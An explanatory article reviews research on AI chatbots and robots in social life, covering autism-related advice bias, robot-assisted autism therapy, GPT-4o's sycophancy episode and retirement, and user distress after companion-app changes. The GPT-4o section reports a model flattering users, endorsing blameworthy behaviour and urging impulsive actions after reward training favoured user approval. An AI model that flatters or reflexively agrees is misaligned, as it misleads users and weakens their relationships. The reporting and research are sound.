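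The researchers suggest that a chatbot could help both people in a conversation adapt to each other, for example by adding a note to a blunt message to explain that directness signals honesty. The recipient would then be expected to do some of the adapting, as Noora's critics want.

General chatbots may also change their advice when told that a user is autistic. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave six models hundreds of everyday dilemmas with two options, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day. They ran each dilemma with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 responses across all their tests.

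With the statement, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, recommending declining in 74% of cases with the statement and 16% without it. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone. All six models are now old, and the researchers forced them to pick one of two options, so today's chatbots may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

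Changing the advice when someone mentions being autistic isn't necessarily inconsistent. Autism can affect whether a noisy bar is a good idea, and they presumably want the chatbot to take it into account. But the chatbot can't tell from the word "autistic" whether this person finds bars exhausting or has been hoping for months that someone would invite them. If it recommends staying home in both cases, it is applying a stereotype, and the advice could leave the second person more isolated.

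The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a chatbot had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. A third objected that "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some became less critical after reading a model's reasons. One had assumed the reasons would be about the user's incompetence, but they mentioned the user's comfort instead.

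Most of the interviewees would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic when asking for advice about other people. Several thought it better to describe the relevant traits, such as struggling in groups, than to give only the label. One recommended asking the same question with and without mentioning autism, then comparing the answers.

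## Autistic children and predictable robots

Noora is for teenagers and adults who can already hold a conversation. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried a similar idea with much younger autistic children, using small robots as practice partners. The robots usually teach skills that come before conversation, such as imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as someone else, for instance when a father points at a dog and his child looks at it too.

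Many autistic people prefer predictable surroundings and find change difficult. University of Twente's *Robots for autistic children*, a summary of Bob Schadenberg's doctoral research, explains that this matters for social skills because a child who is uncomfortable not knowing what will happen next isn't in a state to learn. People are hard to predict even when they are being kind. A therapist may say "well done" with a smile one time and while looking for her pen the next, whereas a robot can say it in the same voice, with the same nod, every time.

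In his 2005 doctoral thesis, Ben Robins explored how a humanoid robot could act as a "social mediator" that encourages autistic children to interact with other people. For example, a boy who won't play with his sister might take turns with her at making a robot wave.

*People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* (Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 experiments and found some support for this. In one, autistic children cooperated more with an adult after playing with a robot called KASPAR. In another, children who had practiced imitation with a robot became better at imitating people, and still were three months later. But in some studies joint attention got worse with a robot, possibly because the children looked at the robot instead of what it was pointing to. Many of the experiments had fewer than 20 autistic participants.

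*The impact of robotic intervention on joint attention in children with autism* tested more directly whether skills practised with a robot carry over to people. The 30 autistic children in the study, aged five and six, did better at a joint attention task with a person after interacting with a robot that could move its eyes. The skill did transfer, but following someone's gaze in a task is much simpler than making a friend. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati reviewed 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and concluded that evidence for lasting benefits beyond the sessions is still limited.

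### Making the robot less predictable

Almost all of these studies compare a robot with a person or with no robot. A robot differs from a person in many ways besides predictability, including size, novelty and flashing lights, so these comparisons can't show whether predictability helps.

In *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021) gave 24 autistic children a robot-assisted program and manipulated the robot's predictability by changing how much its behavior varied. To illustrate, a robot could nod after every right answer, or it could sometimes nod, sometimes wave and sometimes dance.

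The children kept taking part when the robot was less predictable, but over time they may have looked less at the parts of the activity that mattered. Schadenberg and colleagues suggest that this could eventually harm learning, especially in visual tasks such as copying a gesture.

The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns attention, which is necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it. Some autistic people also listen better when they look away, so a child who looks away may still be paying attention. The severity of a child's autistic features and the child's spoken language also affected participation, so the right amount of variation may differ between children.

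Even so, this is one of the few experiments in this field to test a kind of consistency on its own, and its result slightly favors a predictable manner. The experiment doesn't show that children who learn with a very predictable robot will cope better with unpredictable people, because a robot could hold a child's attention and still teach only how to get along with robots.

Predictability also depends on what the child knows. A robot that always responds to a raised hand and never to a shout will seem unpredictable to a child who hasn't worked out the rule. According to the University of Twente, researchers often give predictability as a reason for using robots but don't yet understand the concept well.

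### As good as conventional therapy, with a therapist in the room

The largest recent trials compared robots with therapists. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials of training in imitation, turn-taking and joint attention. In the first, 69 children (average age 4.4) had 12 sessions of either robot-assisted or standard treatment in a clinic. The second used simpler, portable equipment suitable for schools and homes, and gave 63 children (average age 5.9) five sessions. In both trials, the robot groups did as well as the groups given standard treatment.

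The robot also held the children's interest better in the clinic. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, and that children in the second trial imitated better when facing a robot than when facing a person. This is good for the lesson, but slightly worrying if the aim is for children to learn from people.

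A person was present whenever these children worked with a robot. *Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes the system used in the clinic trial. The child sat at a table opposite NAO, a small humanoid robot, while cameras tracked the child's gaze, movements and expressions. Software proposed the robot's next action from a script that therapists had written, and the supervising therapist could reject it and choose another. If the child lost interest, the robot paused the script and tried to regain the child's attention.

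The exercises were highly structured. The robot might raise its arms and say "Do like me!", then give feedback that depended on what the child did. A separate adult sat with the child as a mediator, whether the partner was a robot or a human. The trial therefore mainly tested whether a robot could replace the human partner in an exercise that adults had designed and were watching. It doesn't show that a robot can replace a therapist. It's also unclear how much robots would reduce therapists' workload, as David and colleagues hope, if an adult still has to supervise them.

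The clinic trial ran from March 2017 to December 2018, according to MedPath, so the robot predates today's language models. Its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, lists eight planned sessions of about 45 minutes, twice a week. The published paper reports 12 sessions, which may include assessments. Depending on the count, each child had only about six to nine hours of practice.

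### What "equivalent" means

The clinic trial had an equivalence design, so the researchers have to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction, not just a disadvantage as in the Swedish trial of AI feedback for social anxiety. Suppose they score imitation from 0 to 20 and decide that a 2-point difference would matter. If the robot group finishes 0.3 points ahead, with a confidence interval from 1.1 points behind to 1.7 ahead, the treatments count as equivalent. If the interval runs from 3 points behind to 4 ahead, the difference still isn't statistically significant, but the trial hasn't shown equivalence.

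Even then, as with the feedback in the Swedish trial, two treatments may have similar results because neither works. Four-year-olds change a good deal in six weeks and get used to the tests, so they might have improved somewhat without either treatment. According to The Star, David and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untreated group and would like a future study to include one.

There is good reason to think early behavioral therapy works, which makes the comparison more meaningful. But Cao and colleagues note that it needs to be intensive and extensive, and five sessions are neither. The two treatments in the second trial may have produced equal results partly because neither had time to have much effect.

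Cao and colleagues reported early results from the clinic trial when 21 of the 27 children had finished. Imitation and turn-taking had improved in both groups, but joint attention hadn't. The children's autism symptoms also seemed milder at the end in both groups, though only 11 children had completed that assessment.

*Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes another trial, this one with an untreated group. It reports that children who learned with a NAO robot improved more in communication and social interaction than children who had the same lessons from a therapist or no treatment. The program was 12 weekly sessions of games, stories, songs and dances, according to PsyPost. One of the two measures was a questionnaire for parents, who presumably knew whether their child had seen a robot. But in a Greek trial in the review by Dubois-Sage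 and colleagues, 44 children had training twice a week for three months, and those with a robot gained about as much as those with a therapist alone. So a robot can probably be a useful partner in a structured lesson, but it is unclear whether it is better than a person.

### Taking the robot away

A child who performs well with a robot may be relying on it, so removing the robot is a natural way to test whether the skill transfers. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in the homes of 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China.

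All the children had already been using Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin with a tiny screen, for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned half of the families to continue as usual for eight weeks and the other half to put the robot out of sight and reach. No therapist was involved. Families who kept using Qrobot described conversations, quizzes, stories and games about naming the feelings in pictures.

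Parents or guardians rated the children's social motivation (how much they seek out and enjoy company), empathy and anxiety. The children took a test of emotion understanding, working out what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes. They also answered questions about their own anxiety and low mood. The table shows the averages at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks. The last column gives the difference between the groups at eight weeks, in standard deviations, and which group did better.

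| Outcome | Kept the robot | Robot removed | Difference at the end (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (higher is better) | 35.1 → 32.3 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 35.7 → 41.2 | 1.75, removed |
| Emotion understanding (0–28, higher is better) | 13.8 → 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 14.9 → 16.6 | 1.08, removed |
| Empathy (higher is better) | 37.4 → 36.2 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 37.3 → 40.6 | 0.90, removed |
| Anxiety, rated by parents (lower is better) | 37.8 → 35.4 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 39.1 → 40.2 | 0.92, kept |
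| Anxiety and low mood, rated by children (lower is better) | 64.0 → 45.6 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 67.7 → 68.8 | 2.30, kept |

All five differences were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The children who kept the robot became calmer but less interested in people. Those who lost it became more sociable and empathetic, and were about as anxious as before.

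The parents' accounts were consistent with the measured results. One boy who kept the robot could answer its questions about emotions correctly, but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. Another stayed in a corner with it when guests came. In the group that lost the robot, a girl covered her mother with her own blanket and said, "Mommy, rest." Another child in that group started bringing picture books to his parents in the third week, and sometimes tried to join other children at the playground.

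Meng and colleagues suggest a "comfort trap", in which the predictability and constant availability that calm a child also remove the child's need to practice with less predictable people. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't measure how well the children tolerated uncertainty.

The trial can't show whether the robot had taught the children anything before it disappeared. Their new interest in people might have drawn on skills they had practiced with Qrobot, or the robot might have been holding them back. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test children before they met the robot and follow a similar group that never had one.

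### Parents, picture books and tablets

These effects are very large for this field. When adults gave up AI for two weeks, their loneliness and social contact changed by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In this study, social outcomes differed by 0.9 to 1.75 standard deviations after eight weeks. Children may react more strongly than adults to losing a companion, but results this large from 37 children (three of the original 40 dropped out) are somewhat suspect.

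Parents knew whether the robot had been put away. Those who had put it away may have watched for signs that their child was turning to them, and so noticed more. This could have inflated their ratings of social motivation and empathy. But general optimism doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the same parents saw no improvement in anxiety. For expectations to explain it, parents would have had to expect gains in social motivation and empathy but not in anxiety.

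The test with photographs also favored removal, and it is better evidence because it depends on the child's answers instead of a parent's opinion. Both groups took it three times, so practice alone shouldn't explain the difference. But as the boy with the robot showed, recognizing an expression in a photograph isn't the same as comforting a crying sister.

The scores on this test also vary surprisingly little. The groups' changes differed by 3.9 points, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 4.7, which implies that individual children's changes typically strayed only about 1.3 points from their group's average. The children's version of the test offers four words for each photograph. A child who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 14 on average, but luck would typically move that score by two or three points from one test to the next. The children may have repeated their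 guesses, which would make the scores steadier. Still, another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on these figures.

At the start, children in the removal group had a longer history of autism, presumably counted from diagnosis, averaging 20.8 months compared with 15.2 in the other group. They may already have had more help and been readier to turn to people. Meng and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for age, and the results hardly changed, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, such adjustments work less well in small groups, which may also differ in ways nobody measured.

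Parents in the removal group already rated their children 2.5 points more anxious before anyone took the robot away, which is a third of the final 7.6-point gap.

The anxiety results are odd in another way. Nothing changed at the start of the trial for the children who kept Qrobot, since most had presumably been playing with it for weeks, yet their own ratings of anxiety and low mood fell by 18 points in the next four weeks. If the robot had been keeping children calm, those who lost it should have become more anxious, but they didn't. Perhaps the calming effect builds up slowly and then lasts, or perhaps the families who got to keep the robot were just pleased. The children's ratings are the weakest of the five measures, because 28 of the 40 children needed someone to read the questions aloud, including all the five- and six-year-olds.

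Qrobot did not log its use. Sixteen parents reported that their child used it daily or almost daily, and three reported use on most days, but nobody knows how long the children used it or whether a parent joined in. With usage logs, the researchers could have checked whether the children who spent the most time with the robot lost the most interest in people. They also didn't measure time spent with family and friends, so they treat the idea that the robot replaced time with people as a hypothesis.

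The most important rival explanation may be what the parents did instead of using the robot. Of the 18 families who completed the trial without the robot, 11 reported more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors. A child whose mother starts reading to him every evening may well become more interested in her, whether or not he still has the robot. Nine families reported more time with tablets or television, so some of the children seem to have replaced the robot with another device.

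Meng and colleagues argue that such changes are part of what a robot does to a household, because parents may step back when it keeps a child busy. That is fair if the question is whether removing the robot helped these families, but practical advice depends on what caused the gains. If shared reading produced them, a family could keep the robot for its calming effect and read together as well. A third group that did both would have been very informative.

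### Which differences between the trials matter

The clinic trial and the home trial seem to reach opposite conclusions about robots, but they asked different questions.

| | David and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the robot with | Conventional therapy | Having the robot removed |
| Adults | A therapist supervised | Parents joined in if they wished |
| Tasks | Exercises in imitation, turn-taking and joint attention | Whatever the family chose |
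| Amount | 12 or 5 sessions | Eight weeks, mostly daily |
| End of access | Built into the program | Only for the removal group |

The results don't contradict each other, since a robot could easily be as good as a therapist for a few hours of exercises and still do harm as an everyday companion. The trials differ in too many ways to identify any one difference as the cause of their different results.

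Adult involvement is a strong candidate explanation because it could account for both sets of results. In the clinic, adults chose the task, kept the child on it and could connect it to other people. At home, taking the robot away led many parents to do more with their children. In both cases, the children may have benefited from the adults' attention, which the robot may have supported in the clinic and distracted from at home.

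The structure of the tasks probably matters too. The clinic robot asked for a particular skill and responded according to whether the child showed it. Qrobot's quizzes could do something similar, but a child could also just listen to stories. Feedback made a similar difference to the counseling trainees' empathy. But structure alone can't be enough for skills to transfer, since the boy who ignored his crying sister had no trouble answering the robot's structured questions about feelings.

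The clinic program had a fixed end, which limited how much the robot could become part of a child's life. Unlike removing the robot at home, ending the program didn't test what the children could do without it. A program could do both by shortening the sessions each week and checking each time whether the child uses the skill with someone else.

Meng and colleagues propose robots along these lines. An activity could require a parent or sibling to take a turn, or end with a task such as asking someone how they feel today. The robot could start a breathing exercise when a child is upset, then let a parent take over. Such a robot would still behave predictably but would not always be available. The researchers haven't tested these ideas because they couldn't alter a commercial product like Qrobot.

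The small experiment by Schadenberg and colleagues suggests that too much variation may reduce a child's attention, while the home trial raises the concern that a robot that never varies prepares children poorly for interacting with people. So a robot could also begin with one fixed response and add others once the child is at ease, for example by sometimes pausing before it answers. To test this, researchers could give half of the children a robot that stays the same and half one that gradually varies more, then remove the robots and watch the children play with a classmate.

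### How the children took it

The parents reported no lasting distress after the robot was taken away to see what would happen. One said that the child asked a few times where it had gone and had adapted after about a week.

However, the conditions were unusually gentle. Meng and colleagues had warned parents to expect some disappointment and told them how to respond. Families could pause if a child became seriously upset, and could bring the robot back after eight weeks. The children had owned it for only a few months, and their parents were still there. Someone who had confided in a machine every night for two years would have had none of this preparation if a company switched it off without warning.

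## GPT-4o: constant approval, then sudden replacement

The families who put their robot away knew when it would come back. ChatGPT users had no such assurance in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that some of them considered a friend. A few months earlier, the same model had caused a different problem by agreeing with people far too readily and too consistently.

### The update of April 2025

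OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

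The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose a reply telling Mara that she is right scores 4 out of 10 for quality and 9 for user approval, while a kind but honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 5.0. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.0 to 6.2, even if nobody wanted a flattering model.

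OpenAI's early assessment is that the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore probably contributed, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

The checks before launch had the same weakness as the training. Users give a thumbs-up seconds after a reply, long before someone like Mara finds out whether her sister will speak to her again. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated test results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

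OpenAI also says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so the model had been changing even for people who never switched to another one.

### Approval and the willingness to apologize

GPT-4o still wasn't neutral after the earlier version was restored. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested it and ten other models, all now fairly old. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about bad behavior in which the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

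The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the community had blamed in one of four quarrels from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that took their side or one that did not.

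Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these ratings compared with a critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
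| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, presumably because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Willingness to repair fell by half a point (margin of error about 0.2 to 0.75), which is modest, but the drop came from a single conversation. The letters participants wrote to the other person also differed: 75% of those who had read or heard criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose side the AI had taken.

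More willingness to apologize was probably good in the imagined quarrels, since the forum had blamed that person, but nobody knows who was at fault in the real ones. Some participants may have been describing a partner who treated them badly, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologize would have been bad for them.

The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without it, it's unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The experiments also didn't isolate the reply a therapist would probably aim for, which validates the feeling without accommodating the behavior.

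Coldly worded endorsements misled people about as much as warm, humanlike ones, with no detectable difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. This suggests that developers could keep a chatbot's kind manner and change only its judgments. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound more like a machine probably won't help.

People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9–15% better, trusted its competence and integrity 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence.

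These results don't establish the "dependence" in the paper's title. Wanting to come back after one chat isn't dependence, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone came back or apologized to a real person. But the preference fits OpenAI's experience in April. Training and testing models on what users immediately like tends to produce sycophancy unless something else counteracts it.

### Agreeing with both sisters

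A chatbot that approves of everyone contradicts itself when it is given both sides of a quarrel, as Mara's did with the two sisters. Cheng and colleagues studied only one side of each conflict, so we can only reason about what happens when both people get this approval. Suppose each sister has a 75% chance of apologizing after a critical reply and a 50% chance after a flattering one, as in the letters. If neither influences the other, the chance that nobody apologizes rises from about 6% to 25%. The real figures are surely different because one apology often prompts another, which also makes it worse if the first one never comes.

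The same thing can happen with one user on two different days. A woman who swings between idealizing and devaluing people might tell a chatbot on Monday that her new friend is the only person who has ever understood her, and on Thursday that he never cared. A chatbot that always approves would agree both times. Its judgment of him would change with her mood, so she would have no steadier view to compare with her own. No experiment has tested this, but it is a reason to expect sycophancy to be worse for people with unstable relationships than for the average participant in these studies.

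### Removed, restored and retired

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs GPT-4o's replacement from OpenAI's records. The model came out on May 13, 2024, and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced it, and most users could no longer choose the old model. At the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

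Choosing GPT-4o didn't guarantee getting it, though. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could override any user's choice of model and switch to another mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI did this for safety, and it may well have prevented some dangerous replies, but it meant that the model could change just as the user became upset.

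On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. It also said that it had responded to complaints by making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Anyone who settled on GPT-5.1 had to move again when that model left ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

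Some users tried to keep GPT-4o running themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on these efforts in the days before the retirement, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers then, so a home-made version could run on the real model for a while. But Wu notes that on February 17 OpenAI withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT and left only older ones.

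### What the protesters had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described relying on it as a tool, and some did both. One person had wanted a chance to say goodbye. Another, who had named their GPT-4o companion Rui, wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

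GPT-5 was just as available as GPT-4o, and the app looked the same, but these users missed GPT-4o's recognizable manner. The protest also extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the old model had felt like a friend and reported having "cried all morning".

Many were also angry that nobody had asked them. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief or betrayal. The grief and the anger may therefore have had partly different causes. Giving people a choice of models might calm the anger without consoling those who eventually lose a companion.

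The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. People write such posts to persuade a company, so they have reason to use strong language, and those who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu's collection is much bigger, with 61,846 posts over eight months, but it comes from the same hashtag and has the same bias. Both studies show what the upset users minded, but not how many people were upset or how badly they were affected.

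### Replika in 2023

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale at Replika, whose users had chosen a companion app rather than a general assistant. On February 3, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide without announcing it. Companions that had been flirting the day before replied "let's change the subject". Users described sudden rejection and heartbreak, and moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

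*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Positive and negative posts were about equally common beforehand, at 24 and 23 a day. Afterwards there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The negative share of posts rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for most of the month.

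The researchers checked that the time of year didn't explain this. The negative share had barely changed over the same weeks in 2022, and it fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. So users reacted to what this update did, not to updates in general. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people felt they had lost the original companion because its personality no longer seemed continuous with the one they knew.

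De Freitas summarizes a later comparison of the backlashes to Replika's change and the arrival of GPT-5. The posts about Replika contained more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, which makes sense if companion apps attract or create stronger bonds. In both cases, people who described being attached to the chatbot were more likely to express distress and to long for the old version.

The two changes also differed in kind. Replika's companions turned down advances they had previously welcomed, which resembles rejection by a partner more than a change of tone does. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the bond or the kind of change mattered more.

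### How a software update comes to feel like a loss

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about relationships with AI companions. Knowing that the AI was artificial didn't prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

Namvarpour and colleagues explain the bond by three features that make the relationship seem mutual: the companion responds to what the user has just said, carries on a shared history, and seems to be a particular individual. An update can leave one of these intact and destroy another. If Mara's chatbot kept its memory of her sister but began answering in a brisk, formal voice, she would still have the history but lose the character she had shared it with. An update could also preserve the familiar voice but erase the chatbot's memory of her.

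The posts help describe such losses but can't show how common they are. The researchers searched for words about attachment and distress, so a contented teenager who uses a companion app for fun would hardly appear in the sample. They also used a language model to guess the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of school.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. After excluding chats that only told a story, it found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgment, in 63% of conversations. Only 10.5% contained visible evidence of harm. Strong reliance is therefore not the same as harm, and we can't assume that everyone who relies on a companion would be unable to cope without it.

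Most of these conversations weren't long relationships, however. Half of the histories with usable dates covered about two and a half hours or less. The study also didn't follow anyone through an update, so it doesn't show which kind of reliance makes a loss harder to bear.

### Distressed posts and distressed people

Do and colleagues made the best attempt so far to measure the effect of such changes across platforms. They analyzed about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 disruptions, comparing each community with its own previous three months. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for events that affected everyone.

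After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feeling rose by about 11%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase. Changes that took away something users had relied on for the relationship, as the removal of GPT-4o did, brought a considerably larger rise. The analysis pools all 19 events and gives no separate figure for GPT-4o.

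Even these numbers measure forum posts, not how users in general feel. In the Replika study, the number of posts a day roughly quadrupled after the change, so many of the writers must have posted rarely or never in the weeks before. If upset users come to a forum to complain while contented ones stay away, the share of distressed posts will rise even if most users feel the same as before. The software that labels the posts may also mislabel dramatic protest as despair. But someone who is badly affected may stop posting, which would make the forum look healthier than its members are.

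None of these studies gave the same users a mental health questionnaire before and after an update. It is well established that some people suffered, since hundreds described it in detail, and fairly clear that distressed language became more common. It is unknown how many people became ill, lost sleep for weeks or harmed themselves because of an update.

The distress may also be short-lived. Do and colleagues followed each forum for only two weeks after a disruption, but stress began to decline within that time. Missing a companion for ten days is still a harm, but a different kind from depression that lasts a year.

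### Is it worse for people who fear abandonment?

Theory gives good reason to expect this. A companion that turns cold overnight would confirm what people high in attachment anxiety already fear. De Freitas suggests that updates may even cause anxious attachment by making support unreliable, as an inconsistent parent does. GPT-4o's history would fit this idea well, since OpenAI withdrew the model, restored it after an outcry, sometimes replaced it during emotional conversations, and then withdrew it permanently.

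No study appears to have tested this. The research on GPT-4o and Replika doesn't report whether people with more fear of abandonment suffered more, and nobody has measured attachment before and after an update to see whether it changed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists product withdrawal among the traits that could hurt users, but doesn't test its hypotheses.

The closest evidence is an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, particularly if they were more attached to the AI. But a securely attached person can be very fond of a companion without fearing that it will leave. Do and colleagues also found no detectable difference when a disruption affected children or people with health problems, but they had few such events, and being young or ill isn't the same as fearing abandonment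 either.

The expectation could also be wrong. Anxiously attached people may protest the loudest and then recover quickly because they turn to someone else for reassurance. Avoidant people might say nothing on Reddit despite losing the only listener they had ever confided in. A user who blames the company may not feel abandoned by the companion. Some #Keep4o posts, for example, treated GPT-4o as a fellow victim, taken away by people who had no right to do so.

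Developers could find out fairly easily, since they often know months ahead that they will retire a model. While the old model is still running, they could ask volunteers about attachment, mood and sleep, then let a randomly chosen half keep it for six more weeks. If fear of abandonment makes the loss harder, the difference in distress between the two halves should be largest among people who scored high on attachment anxiety. The researchers should also ask whom people turned to, because some users may respond to the loss by getting back in touch with family or friends.

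### Companions that depend on a company

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back because it was still in business and still had the model. Other users have had less luck. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, 15 involved safety, regulation or other outside rules, 11 involved money or the organization, and five involved ordinary product development (one event counts twice). Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, closed after a funding round fell through. Users of the companion app Soulmate got about a week's notice before it shut down.

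A companion can also change or disappear while the service stays open. Character.AI removed some characters because of copyright claims. In late 2025, it first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then ended open-ended chats for them. When it introduced a new model, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities.

How a company handles the end seems to matter. In the Reddit data, loneliness rose more sharply when users got no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using the old version for a time. A general explanation or apology didn't count as help. But the data cover only 19 events, and companies that offered help may also have differed in other ways, such as how much their users had relied on the product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that no platform had yet deliberately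 designed an ending for these relationships, so there are few examples to learn from. Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations, and Embodied supported a community project to keep Moxie's basic functions working, but both companies did this only after deciding to stop offering the product in its old form.

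## How consistent developers ask their models to be

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out rules for how the company's models should behave, with sample replies labeled as compliant or as violations. OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" less than three months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

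Both companies present these documents as goals, admit that their models don't always meet them, and keep revising the documents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users under 18 in December 2025. In August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond when a user starts from a false premise.

### Which rules can an app switch off?

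OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. The October 2025 version of these rules covers most of the kinds of consistency that matter for relationships, with some ranked higher than others.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Support the user's ties to other people | Root | Nobody |
| Apply the same standards to similar cases | Root | Nobody |
| Don't lie, even to be kind | User | The user or the app's developer, by explicit instruction |
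| Don't flatter or automatically agree | User | The user or the app's developer, by explicit instruction |
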